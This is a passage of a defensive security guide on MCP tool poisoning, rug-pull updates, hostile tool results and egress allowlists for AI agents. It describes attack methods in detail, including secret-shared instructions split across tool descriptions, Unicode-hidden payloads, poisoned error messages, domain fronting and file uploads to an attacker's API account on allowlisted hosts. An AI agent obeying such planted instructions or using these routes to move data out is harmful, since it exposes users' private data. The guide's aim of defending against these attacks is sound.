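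Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ShareLock*, developed a much stealthier version using Shamir's threshold scheme, a method from cryptography. The scheme splits a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them reveal it and any smaller number reveal nothing. Suppose the secret is 7 and the threshold is two shares. The secret's owner draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 3x + 7, and gives out three of its points, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), as shares. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret. A single point gives no clue, because a line can be drawn through it to any value on the axis. Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines, and practical versions use arithmetic with remainders. The secret can also be text, which a program first converts into numbers.

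In the ShareLock attack, the attacker encodes a malicious instruction as several harmless-looking shares and places them in the descriptions of different tools. A later server update adds a trigger that leads the agent to combine the shares and recover the instruction. Removing one tool may not stop the attack if enough shares remain. Liu, Han and colleagues tested ShareLock in four multi-tool scenarios, with several mainstream models and two MCP clients, and report an average attack success rate above 90%. ShareLock also evaded description-based detection much better than attacks that put the whole instruction in one tool.

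Someone who reads fewer descriptions than the threshold cannot recover the instruction. But the shares have to appear somewhere, so a reviewer can still ask what each unexplained number or string is for. The trigger is also new text, so an operator who reviews updates may catch it.

Tools can be dangerous together even if every description is honest. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examines attacks in which hostile outside content leads an agent to use one legitimate tool to read private data and another to send it out. The study found 1,062 tools, across 370 servers, that could be used in such an attack. A reviewer should therefore check whether an agent's tools together meet Willison's three conditions for data theft, and check again whenever someone adds a tool.

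### What safety annotations are worth

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes four optional labels that MCP lets publishers attach to a tool. `readOnlyHint` means that the tool only reads data, and `destructiveHint` means that the tool's actions are irreversible. `idempotentHint` means that repeating a call has the same effect as making it once, and `openWorldHint` means that the tool deals with outside services. A host may let tools labeled read-only run without asking the user.

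Many tools have no annotations. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those in the official registry that run on the user's own machine and come as packages for npm, a JavaScript package system. Only 195 started, and 1,626 of their 2,766 tools (58.8%) had no annotations. Developers seem to decide whether to annotate once for a whole server, since 72 servers had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. In an earlier, hand-picked sample, 41.5% of tools had no annotations.

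Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, queried 98,291 remotely hosted tools and found that 26.0% had no annotations. The share is this low because a single publisher, which filled in every label, supplied 45% of the tools. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no annotations.

A label from an untrusted server proves little because the publisher writes it and the protocol doesn't verify it. The MCP specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, as Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They found that Microsoft's code editor VS Code normally asks the user before an MCP call but skips the question for tools labeled read-only, which gives an attacker a reason to put that label on a harmful tool.

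Wrong labels also occur without an attacker. Yao and colleagues paired 41 open-source host programs with tools that could do lasting harm, including by sending messages. In 74.9% of the pairs, the call could run without a person's approval. If every host required approval for every tool that its publisher had not marked as safe, the figure would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve harmful tools labelled as safe, and counting tools that the first search missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%. Under that rule, users would also have to approve 82% of the harmless tools in the study, up from 20%. At present, marking a tool as destructive makes no difference in 39 of the 41 hosts.

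Even an accurate label may not indicate whether a tool can be used to steal data. A tool that looks up bank details and changes nothing is accurately labelled read-only, even if it receives thirty invoices in the process. `openWorldHint` is more relevant, but it doesn't identify what the tool sends or to whom. A reviewer can reasonably treat a warning label as a reason for caution, since a publisher gains little by inventing one, but should give no weight to a reassuring label from an unknown publisher.

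### Planning without the suspect descriptions

If review cannot settle whether a description is safe, an operator can try to limit its influence while the agent works. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Tool-Guard, a defence against descriptions that misdirect the agent's use of other tools, as in Invariant Labs' email experiment. In one example, a user asks for a bank transfer, and the poisoned description of an account-backup tool leads the agent to email the account details to an attacker.

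Tool-Guard checks each proposed call before it runs. One check uses a model to judge whether the call fits the user's request and the steps already taken. The other tests whether the arguments come from the request or from earlier tool results, which should expose an email address that appears in neither. Neither check includes the tool descriptions, so instructions in a poisoned description cannot reach the checker directly.

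If a call fails, Tool-Guard moves the tool that the agent was about to use, here the email tool, to a separate list. The agent then plans its next step twice, once with only the tools on that list and once with only the others. The email tool remains available, but the agent cannot see the backup tool's description when it considers using the email tool. If both plans propose a call, Tool-Guard picks one and checks it in the same way.

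Shi, Wang and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel and office work. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 10.3% to zero. (Zero successes in 97 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.) With GPT-4o, it averaged 1.5% over five runs. They also tried adaptive attacks. Adding false justifications to the poisoned text did not work, and an automated search that kept rewriting the text succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% with no defence. They did not try human attackers or reinforcement learning, both of which Nasr and colleagues used against other defences.

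The checks provide most of the protection against attacks. In a test with GPT-4o, the checks alone gave the same attack success rate as the full system, 2.1%. But without isolated planning, the agent completed 56% of its tasks instead of 72%, and 27% instead of 59% when under attack. Isolation lets the agent continue after a check blocks a call.

Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. The average banking task took 15 seconds instead of 4, a delay that may be acceptable for a payment but irritating in a chat. A poisoned description could still disrupt the work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the defended agent completed 62% of its tasks without an attack and 38% under attack.

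The AgentDojo attacks all aimed to misuse a second tool, for example to send money or forward email. A request for "relevant context" instead gets the data out in an argument to the tool that the user's task requires. If the agent had already opened the invoices for a legitimate reason, the call would fit the task and its contents would come from an earlier tool result, so both checks might well pass it. A schema with no `context` field would block that call.

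## Changes after approval and text first seen at run time

Removing the `context` field from the enrichment server's schema fixes only the schema that the reviewer read. The server can send a different one the next day, and the agent may use the tool for months. An approval can go out of date in three ways:

- The description changes. In Microsoft's invoice story, an update added a passage to the text that the model reads.
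- The description stays the same, but the server's code changes, or a package that the code depends on does.
- The description and the code both stay the same, but the tool returns hostile text that did not exist at the time of the review, such as an email that arrived this morning.

Security researchers often use the term "rug pull" for a malicious change to a tool's description or behaviour after the tool has been approved. Hostile text in a tool's result involves no change to the tool itself, so methods that detect changes will not find it.

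### One added line in postmark-mcp

The best-documented real case dates from September 2025. It involved postmark-mcp, a package on the JavaScript registry npm that offered an MCP server for Postmark, a service companies use to send email from their software. Postmark had nothing to do with the package. Koi Security, which discovered the attack, found that the publisher had copied the code from Postmark's genuine repository. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the attacker a blind copy of every email. The package had 1,500 downloads a week, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, and the stolen messages could include password reset links.

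Koi Security's account suggests that the extra line was the only change, which means the description stayed the same. Comparing the old and new descriptions would then have found nothing, but comparing the code in versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have shown a reviewer a new line that added a recipient to every email.

Postmark and Koi Security both stress that the attacker built up trust over 15 harmless versions. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the attacker published the 15 versions in two days, and a long version history is poor evidence of a track record. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) shows that a public database of malicious packages listed the attack on 26 September. An operator who waited two weeks before installing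 any update would have had that warning in time. Waiting works only if someone else finds the attack first, and it delays security fixes.

Confirmed cases like this are rare. PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull*, a vendor's reference page, reports no confirmed rug pull with named victims against a production MCP deployment as of April 2026. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry and found no tool poisoning. The scanner matched known patterns, so it would have missed disguised instructions.

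### What MCP requires when a tool changes

The current Model Context Protocol specification, the July 2026 revision, lets a server change its tools at any time, and a hostile server can withhold the change notice. The specification does not require a client to ask for approval again, whether it receives a notice or detects the new text itself. The maintainers plan the next revision for 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

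Even an honest notice only prompts the client to fetch the list again, not to get the new text approved, as Rashidi (2026) points out in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*. Rashidi built a working malicious server and tried eight ways of getting hostile text to a model, one of which swapped a tool's description after the user had approved a harmless version. All eight delivered the text, and the protocol did not require a new approval for any of them. Rashidi tested an earlier revision of the protocol, but the July revision added no rule on renewed approval.

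The July revision requires servers to state how long a client may treat a tool list as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) uses five minutes in its example and warns that the tools may change sooner. While a client uses its stored copy, the model keeps reading the approved text even if the server's behavior has changed. A server can also mark its list as public, which lets a shared gateway store one copy for all its users. This makes the gateway a convenient place to check descriptions, but a poisoned copy there could reach every user.

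Clients must distrust annotations from untrusted servers, but the specification lets each client decide which servers to trust. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged in a March blog post that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. Those clients would still trust a server that becomes malicious after installation.

Asking users to approve each call would give them another chance to catch a changed tool, but few hosts do this. Yao and colleagues found that 32 of the 41 hosts they studied had no approval step for ordinary MCP calls by default, and only seven prompted the user every time. In most of these hosts, an agent could start using a changed tool without anyone seeing the new text or the call.

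A host that asks for approval must tie that approval to the content, not just to a name. Practical DevSecOps' *What is a Rug Pull Attack in MCP?* describes a flaw in Cursor (CVE-2025-54136). Cursor approved an entry in a configuration file once, then ran whatever command that entry contained each time the user opened the project.

### Keeping an approval valid

The protocol does not require re-approval, so an operator has to enforce it in the host or in a gateway between the host and its servers.

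1. Store the full description. The raw response saved during the review, with its schemas and annotations, serves as the baseline. Long lists arrive in pages, and the tools may change between requests, so fetch the whole list from the beginning. If the list depends on the account, save a copy for each level of access. Without these copies, nobody can establish later what the reviewer approved.

2. Compute a hash of each definition. A hash is a checksum produced by a function such as SHA-256. Put the fields in a fixed order first, and prepare the text in the same way every time. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, got 34 false alarms in 781 checks because one program removed surrounding spaces before hashing and another did not. The preparation must keep invisible characters, or a change that consists only of them would go unnoticed.

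3. Compare the hashes at every fetch. Checking once per connection is no longer enough, because the July revision removed sessions from the protocol and a host may fetch the list several times during one conversation. The comparison has to happen before the text reaches the model. It covers any change to the description, even an unannounced one, but no change to the code alone.

4. Block on a difference. Hide a new or changed tool from the model until someone approves it. Refusing calls to the tool is not enough, because its description can alter how the agent uses other tools, as Invariant Labs' email experiment showed. This step prevents harm from a changed description only if the reviewer then makes the right decision.

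5. Show the reviewer the changed lines. Put the old and new text side by side and make every invisible character visible. Rashidi hid an instruction in Unicode's TAG block, a set of 128 character codes that ordinary programs do not display. The approval screen showed nothing, while the model received the instruction intact. The reviewer should also reread the rest of the description, since a short addition can change what the older text means. This step covers mistakes by the reviewer, though not all of them.

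6. Pin package versions. For a server on the operator's own machine, specify the exact version of the package and keep a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package it depends on. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined 1,063 public coding-agent setups with MCP configuration and found that 24.5% left at least one MCP package unpinned. Pinning covers changes to the code, and usually to the description as well, because both come in the package. It does not cover a program that downloads more code or text when it runs.

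7. Pin the address of a remote server. In Kraishan's census, 370 of the 8,900 servers with more than one version (4.2%) had moved their remote endpoint to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan believes most of these were routine migrations, but a client cannot tell a migration from a takeover. This step covers a change of host and nothing that happens on the approved host.

8. Log the text the model received. Record the hash of each description, since the full text is already in storage, and save every tool result and every call's arguments in full. The log prevents nothing, but it can help an investigator work out whether a description, a code change or a result misled the agent. It will contain private data, so the operator should restrict who can read it.

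The client cannot pin the code of a remote server. The server's operator can replace the program between calls while keeping the address, description and schema identical, or run different code for one customer. Test calls may reveal a fault but cannot rule out a change that affects only certain inputs. If the publisher releases the code, running a pinned copy locally is safest. Otherwise, approving the tool means trusting whoever runs the server, and the reviewer should say so in the register. A contract can require the operator to give notice of changes, but it does not help the client detect unannounced ones.

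The official registry does not store tool definitions, and none of the 72,606 version records Kraishan collected from it contained them. An operator who wants to know whether a tool's description has changed has to query the server.

### What a signature proves

A publisher uses a private key to add a digital signature to a text. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If someone alters the text in transit, the check fails.

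Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, that the protocol requires no cryptographic proof of a server's identity or of the integrity of its content. Clients rely instead on the server's web address or its location on the user's machine. Signatures would fill this gap, and Shen and colleagues recommend signing tool definitions, along with other controls.

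If postmark-mcp users had required a signature from Postmark's own key, the impostor could not have supplied one. If they had instead accepted whatever key signed the first version, the impostor could have signed version 1.0.16 with the same key and passed the check. An honest publisher can also sign a poisoned description by mistake, or lose control of the key. Rashidi similarly points out that under schemes that authenticate tool definitions, a properly registered tool can still have hidden instructions in its description.

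A hash proves even less, because it shows only that a text has not changed. Both checks can preserve a reviewer's decision, whether that decision was good or bad.

### The workload for ten servers

Legitimate updates set off the same alarm as malicious ones. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 published versions of 515 MCP servers, about 18 per server. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. Common changes included rewording a tool's description, adding a tool and adding an optional parameter.

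Eighteen versions mean 17 updates after the first, so an agent that uses ten such servers would be exposed to about 170 updates. MCP was less than two years old at the time of the study, so that is at least three updates every two weeks. Servers in the benchmark that Liu, Hu and colleagues built had about ten tools each. If the agent starts with 100 tools, about 33 will have changed by the latest version and 22 will be deprecated, and there will be new tools to review.

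A reviewer who reads only the changed lines and spends ten minutes on each update would need about 28 hours for 170 updates. Rereading all ten of a server's tools after each update, at ten minutes per tool, would take about 280 hours. Neither estimate includes time to read code.

The load could be much lower. In Kraishan's census, servers had about 3.4 versions each over at most 11 months, which would mean only about 24 updates for ten servers. But the registry includes many obscure projects (the median server has one GitHub star), and an operator would normally prefer actively maintained servers.

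Watching only the servers that change often may miss most changes. Bharti tested this approach on the short summaries in the official registry, which are separate from tool descriptions. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught only about 20% of the known servers whose summaries changed in the following period. Comparing hashes takes very little compute, so there is no reason to leave any server out.

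The main limit on reviewing tool changes is the reviewer's attention. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* reports that false alarms come mainly from ordinary version updates, and recommends sending these to a re-approval queue instead of raising a security alert. This spares the security team, but someone still has to review the queue. A person who has approved a hundred harmless rewordings may well approve the next one at a glance, and an attacker can hide one hostile sentence in a long update.

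Sorting the changes reduces the number of decisions people have to make. Software can automatically accept the removal of a tool or a tighter limit on an argument. A person needs to read any new wording. A new argument, a new recipient or a mention of another tool needs a full review. Honest developers often add optional arguments, so a new one is not a sign of an attack, but the reviewer still has to consider what data the agent will put in it.

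Skipping versions also reduces the number of comparisons, because the reviewer compares the approved version directly with the latest. An operator who updates pinned local servers once a quarter makes at most eight comparisons per server in two years instead of 17. Urgent security fixes can go through sooner. Fewer updates also make the agent more reliable. When Liu, Hu and colleagues simulated realistic changes to servers, task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

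With a remote server, the operator cannot choose when to update. Blocking a changed tool stops any work that depends on it, so reviewers are under the most pressure to approve changes quickly on remote servers, where they usually cannot see the code. The operator should decide in advance which tasks can wait a day and who may approve a change in an emergency. Remote servers also fail often, and each replacement needs its own review. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested 1,869 remote servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks.

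### Hostile text in results

An email tool that passed review on Monday may return a message on Thursday that someone wrote on Wednesday. The tool's description is still accurate, and its code is still the approved version. Hashing the results would not help, because they are supposed to differ between calls.

In their post on annotations, the MCP maintainers describe an attack in which researchers planted instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. An agent could read the event through an MCP calendar server, and it also had a tool that ran code on the user's machine, so the instructions could lead to harm. The attack did not require a change to either tool, and a reviewer could not have read the event before it was created.

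A reviewer can still establish who could write the text a tool returns. A currency converter returns text from its publisher, while a calendar tool returns text from anyone who can get an event onto the calendar. The maintainers advise regarding anything a tool treats as external as a possible source of untrusted content. The reviewer should record these sources for each tool and check whether its results can include links, because the client may fetch more text from those links.

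Some tools do not need to return free text. MCP lets a publisher declare an output schema, which sets the form of a tool's results. The specification's weather example returns temperature and humidity as numbers, which cannot contain a written instruction, but it returns conditions as text. Limiting conditions to a fixed list, such as "clear", "cloudy" and "rain", would keep instructions out of that field too. The schema protects the model only if the client enforces it, which the specification recommends but does not require. For compatibility with older clients, the specification also recommends that servers send a second copy of the data as ordinary text. A host that passes this copy to the model loses the protection, because a hostile server can write anything there. An output schema is also little use for an email tool, which has to return what other people wrote.

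Error messages are easy to overlook. The specification recommends giving them to the model so that it can correct a call and try again, and its example is a message rejecting a departure date in the past. A hostile server could reject a valid call and say that the next attempt must include the contents of a certain file. This could resemble an ordinary correction, since fixing a failed call often means supplying something that was missing. One of Rashidi's eight methods placed hostile text in an error message.

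An operator can also run a detector over results before the model reads them, although adaptive attacks will get past some of these checks too.

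## Setting an egress policy and what it guarantees

Some hostile text will get past reviewers, hash checks and detectors, and an agent may follow it. An egress policy limits where the agent can then send data. The policy has to cover every route by which data can leave, so setting one starts with listing those routes.

### The steps of setting a policy

1. List every component that can open a connection. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, argue that web browsing, API calls, messaging, email, shell commands and add-on skills all need the same controls, because an attacker who finds one route blocked can try another. Of the four open-source agents they studied, only NemoClaw filtered traffic this thoroughly. The list should also include MCP servers, package installers, background helpers and the service that looks up domain names.

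2. Refuse everything by default, so that a connection without a rule fails. This should include internal network addresses and the cloud provider's metadata address, from which a program on a cloud machine can often obtain credentials.

3. Route permitted traffic through a proxy that the agent cannot alter. A proxy is a program that relays connections and can refuse them. Telling the agent's programs to use one is not enough, because a program can ignore the setting and connect directly. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested coding agents behind a proxy that ran under the administrator's account. A firewall rule rejected any traffic that avoided the proxy, whether it came from the agent or from a program the agent had started.

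4. Add destinations one at a time, each with a reason and an owner. An exact hostname is safer than a wildcard such as `*.example.com`, which permits every subdomain. Each kind of agent should have its own list. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes nine agents at a healthcare company, where the research and development agents could reach only a model provider, GitHub and a project tracker. An internal copy of a package registry can also replace a public destination.

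5. Run the policy in logging mode. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, used a proxy that could record what a policy would refuse without blocking anything. (They were training models, and wanted to stop them from looking up answers.) The operator should use test data at this stage, since nothing prevents a theft, and should not simply copy the log into the allowlist, because an attacker's server could be in it.

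6. Enforce the policy and review the refusals. Zarov and colleagues' proxy gave a reason with each refusal, so tools failed at once instead of hanging. A refusal can mean a forgotten dependency or an attempted theft, and a person should decide which. The operator also needs to check that enforcement works. Claude Code versions before 2.0.55 allowed connections to any server when the allowlist was empty. Davidovich and colleagues tried to get around their own restrictions before each run and discarded the run if any restriction was inactive.

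### What different filters check

| Filter | What it checks | What it breaks | What can still leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Numeric address and port | Access to services whose addresses change | Data sent to other sites at an allowed address |
| Hostname | The name a program asks for | Programs that cannot use the proxy | Any data sent to an allowed host |
| Full request | Host, path and method, after decryption | Programs that reject the proxy's certificate | Data inside a permitted request |
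| Per-program rules | Which program is connecting, along with any of the above | Programs that nobody has declared | Data sent by an approved program |

Filtering by IP address works with any kind of traffic and suits an internal database at a fixed address, but it works poorly for outside services. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design for agents on Kubernetes, calls address rules insufficient for outside services because their addresses change. Maiti reports that such changes forced periodic updates to the policy.

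A proxy that filters by hostname compares the requested name with the allowlist. Claude Code's sandbox does this without decrypting the traffic, so it relies on the name the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this through domain fronting, where a program names an allowed host when it opens the connection, then requests a different host inside the encrypted traffic. If the same content delivery network serves both hosts, the request may reach the second.

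Tools that ignore the proxy, including plain `ssh` and most database drivers, stop working. Docker's agent sandboxes similarly block non-HTTP traffic. Exempting a broken tool from the sandbox opens another route out. According to Anthropic, an exempted `git` command can reach any host.

To filter full requests, the proxy has to decrypt each one, check it and encrypt it again. The agent's programs must therefore trust a certificate authority that the operator controls. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes adding one to the trusted lists of both the operating system and individual programming languages. Programs that accept only one particular certificate, a practice called certificate pinning, still failed. Because the proxy decrypts requests, it can read passwords and private data, so it needs strong protection.

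Decrypting traffic allows much finer rules. In one audit by Zarov and colleagues, 24 of 66 training sessions fetched the task's own code repository or its published solution from GitHub. Blocking the network entirely would have stopped some tasks from installing the software they needed. Rules on URL paths let the researchers allow a host but block the parts of it that contained solutions.

Restricting HTTP methods does not by itself prevent data from leaking. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026) suggests permitting GET requests, which normally fetch data, and blocking POST and PUT, which normally send it. But a GET request can carry private data in the web address, so the policy also has to restrict the full address, including anything after a question mark.

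NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox also pairs each destination with the programs that may use it, so an unapproved program can't reach an approved address. This requires more setup. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* lists Claude Code as fully covered, but the proxy blocks all of Codex's calls to its model until the operator writes a policy for Codex. Per-program rules also do little if the approved program, such as the Python interpreter, will run whatever code the agent writes.

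### The guarantee

Let D be the set of allowed destinations. If the policy covers every route and enforcement works, data can go directly only to destinations in D.

This does not rule out exfiltration, because an attacker may be able to receive data at a place in D, or at a place to which something in D passes it on. Let D⁺ contain D and every place that data can reach through it. For each place p in D⁺, let S(p) be the private data that the agent can cause to arrive there, and R(p) the data that an attacker can read there. The policy prevents exfiltration only if

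S(p) ∩ R(p) = ∅ for every p in D⁺

This means the agent must not be able to get private data to any place where an attacker can read it. An operator can reduce S(p) by limiting what the agent may read or send. R(p) is much harder to establish, because it depends on other companies' systems and on whether an attacker can open an account on the same service.

The strongest argument for egress control is that the first part of the guarantee does not depend on anyone recognising the injection. Nasr and colleagues defeated detectors by changing the text until it passed. Rewording has no effect on an allowlist, because the proxy checks the destination, not the text that led the agent there. Podala Narasimha assumes that a successful attacker fully controls the agent's choice of tools and arguments, and requires the network policy to hold even then.

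The guarantee weakens if an attacker can deceive a person or model that is able to add hosts to D. For example, a tired developer might approve a new host at a prompt. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent names the hosts that each command needs, and a separate classifier model decides whether to allow them. Text that misleads both models can get the attacker's server added to D while that command runs. The settings `strictAllowlist` and `allowManagedDomainsOnly` make Claude Code refuse such additions.

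### An allowlist for the invoice agent

Microsoft's invoice agent is a good candidate for a short list because its work is so predictable. Suppose the company runs the agent, the vendor list server and the Outlook connector on its own machine, and the enrichment server belongs to a third party. With made-up names for everything except Microsoft's services, the policy could be:

| Program | Destination | Permitted traffic | Reason | Owner |
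|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | `model.example.com` | POST to `/v1/messages` | Run the model | Platform team |
| Agent | `enrich.example.net` | POST to `/mcp` | Check bank details | Accounts payable |
| Vendor list server | `10.0.4.12`, port 5432 | Database queries | Read vendors and invoices | Finance systems |
| Outlook connector | `graph.microsoft.com` | GET under `/v1.0/me/messages`; POST to exactly that path | Read mail and create drafts | Accounts payable |
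| Outlook connector | `login.microsoftonline.com` | POST to the company's own sign-in path | Sign in | Identity team |

The database has an IP rule because its driver probably cannot use the proxy. The Outlook rule lets the connector create a draft, which an analyst can check and send. This rule has to match the POST path exactly, because the command to send a draft uses a longer path that begins the same way.

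Suppose the publisher of the vendor list server releases an update with one extra line of code that posts every query result to `collect.example.org`, and the reviewer misses it. When an analyst asks about a supplier, the server reads the invoices and tries to send them. The egress policy blocks the connection because no rule permits that destination, and the log records which program attempted it.

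The policy does not stop the theft in Microsoft's story. An MCP client sends every call to a remote server as a POST to the same path, with the tool's name and arguments in the request body, so a call with one supplier's bank details and a call with a summary of thirty invoices both match the rule for `enrich.example.net`.

Removing the enrichment server from the list would close this route, but the agent could no longer check bank details. A gateway that reads the request body and enforces the stricter schema from the rewritten tool description would be less disruptive, and it would block the extra parameter in Microsoft's story. Tracking sensitive data inside the agent could reduce what still leaks through the vendor's name.

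### Current defaults in coding agents

Claude Code's sandbox on a developer's own machine is off by default. Once it is on, its list of allowed domains starts empty, and in ordinary use Claude Code asks the developer about each new host. Several other defaults favour convenience:

- If the sandbox cannot start, commands run without it.
- If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to retry it outside.
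- In `bypassPermissions` mode, the proxy allows hosts that are not on the list.

An organisation can change all three through its managed settings. It should turn on `sandbox.enabled`, `failIfUnavailable` and `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, and turn off `allowUnsandboxedCommands`. Developers can still exempt particular commands in their own settings. The allowlist does not cover WebFetch, the agent's built-in tool for reading web pages. WebFetch needs separate permission rules or a boundary around the whole process.

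Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud have broader access. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes four levels: None, Trusted, Full and Custom. The default, Trusted, allows a long list of package registries, code hosts and cloud services. Traffic to MCP connectors bypasses the list at every level because it goes through Anthropic's own servers. GitHub operations go through a separate proxy with tighter rules than a hostname filter could impose, such as letting the agent push code only to the branch it is working on.

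OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar choice for the cloud version of its coding agent, Codex. Each environment has internet access either off or on. If it is on, the operator can start with an empty allowlist, a preset called "Common dependencies" or unrestricted access, and can limit the HTTP methods. OpenAI recommends allowing only the access that the task requires. For Codex on a developer's machine, *Securing Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the network proxy's default mode enforces domain and method rules, while a second mode, "full", allows all traffic and only logs it.

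Products can also add destinations the operator did not list. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes one firewall for workflows that run Claude, Codex or Gemini, but each agent adds its own built-in list of domains. The operator should therefore get the complete list from the running system and treat that as D.

### How broad a usable list becomes

An August 2026 evaluation by Davidovich and colleagues shows how large an allowlist for general programming can become. They tested twelve combinations of model and coding agent on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Their strictest policy allowed 205 domains, in a list adapted from Anthropic's default for cloud sessions. The list included code hosts, package registries for about a dozen programming languages, container registries, Linux distributions and monitoring services. Fifteen entries were wildcards, including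 `*.amazonaws.com`, which covers storage that any Amazon customer can rent.

The benchmark's own solutions used 30 outside domains. Even this list left out 21 of them, and the researchers deliberately did not add them. Yet the network policy alone made impossible only one task, which required a file available only from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Every other missing item had an equivalent on an allowed host. For example, one task normally downloads a model from Hugging Face, but the researchers found an identical copy in Amazon's storage.

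This flexibility keeps agents useful, but it also makes the policy a weaker barrier. Allowed hosts that offer so many kinds of material probably also have many places where an attacker could receive data. Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much their restrictions reduced agents' usefulness, not how well the restrictions prevented attacks.

The restrictions reduced task success modestly. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, agents succeeded 72.5% of the time with no restrictions, 66.9% without administrator rights, and 65.1% when the researchers also added the network allowlist, made system files read-only and tightened privileges further. Those last three changes together lowered the rate by 1.8 percentage points, so the allowlist probably accounted for only a small part of the overall drop. The task that the network policy ruled out is about 1% of the full benchmark.

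However, the allowlist caused many interruptions. Of the 2,051 runs with complete records under the strictest policy, 500 (24%) had at least one network refusal, and those runs averaged 10.5 refusals. In one task, agents needed a statistics package whose usual source was not on the list. They tried one mirror after another before finding the package in an allowed Linux repository. Across all tasks, successful runs under the full set of restrictions took 13% longer than unrestricted ones and used 26% more tokens.

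These persistent attempts also make refusals harder to review. An agent that tries ten mirrors for a package leaves ten refusals in the log, and a reviewer could easily overlook an attempted theft among them. Grouping refusals by program and destination would help. An invoice agent with five permitted destinations has no reason to search for software, so it should produce far fewer refusals, and each one deserves a closer look.

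## Leaks through permitted destinations and unfiltered paths

When stolen data goes to a permitted destination, the filter doesn't block it, so there is no refusal to review. To find leaks in advance, a reviewer has to check who could read data sent to each allowlist entry, then look for traffic that never reaches the filter. Most of the cases below are demonstrations by security researchers, not thefts from known victims.

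### Services that accept an attacker's account

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran code in a virtual machine that blocked most outside addresses. Its allowlist included `api.anthropic.com` because the product depends on Anthropic's API. The API is a shared service, which means that many customers, including an attacker, can hold accounts under the same network address.

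In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that this one address was enough to steal files. PromptArmor, a company that looks for security flaws in AI products, gave Cowork a folder of real estate files and a document with instructions hidden in tiny white text. The instructions told the agent to upload a file to Anthropic's file storage using the attacker's API key. The file then appeared in the attacker's account, and Cowork never asked the user for approval. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but a similar attack worked on Opus 4.5, which resists injections better.

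The proxy allowed the connection because the host was approved. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, acknowledges that the data got out even though the sandbox worked. Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as a grant of capabilities, since a misled agent can use every function available at that address. It fixed the leak by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. This proxy passes requests to the API only if they carry the session token issued to that machine, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to happen inside the machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

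The leak was already public when Cowork came out. *Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, described it in Claude's chat product. The default network setting there was labeled "Package managers only" but also allowed Anthropic's API, and a single upload could hold 30 MB. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as out of scope within an hour, then said five days later that it should have accepted the report. Rehberger had suggested restricting the sandbox to the logged-in user's own account, which is close to what Anthropic eventually built.

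Other operators have the same problem with any cloud storage, messaging or model service on their lists. Anthropic warns administrators of Claude Desktop that an agent's shell can reach a shared host with any account's credentials. A hostname filter cannot prevent this, because the credential is inside the encrypted request. A proxy that decrypts traffic can remove any credential the program supplied and add the company's own. Some storage services also accept a signature in the web address, so the proxy has to check the address too.

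### Wildcard addresses

Developers often add a wildcard to an allowlist because they want the agent to reach one particular storage bucket. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) warns about `*.blob.core.windows.net` as well as `*.amazonaws.com`, which was on Davidovich and colleagues' list. An attacker's storage can match either pattern, and the proxy has only the hostname to check.

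Listing the exact hostname fixes this, unless the service puts the customer's name in the path, in which case the rule has to cover the path too. Reviewers also need to know what an entry means in their product. In the firewall for GitHub's Copilot agent, a domain entry allows all its subdomains even without an asterisk, while a full URL allows only that path and the ones below it.

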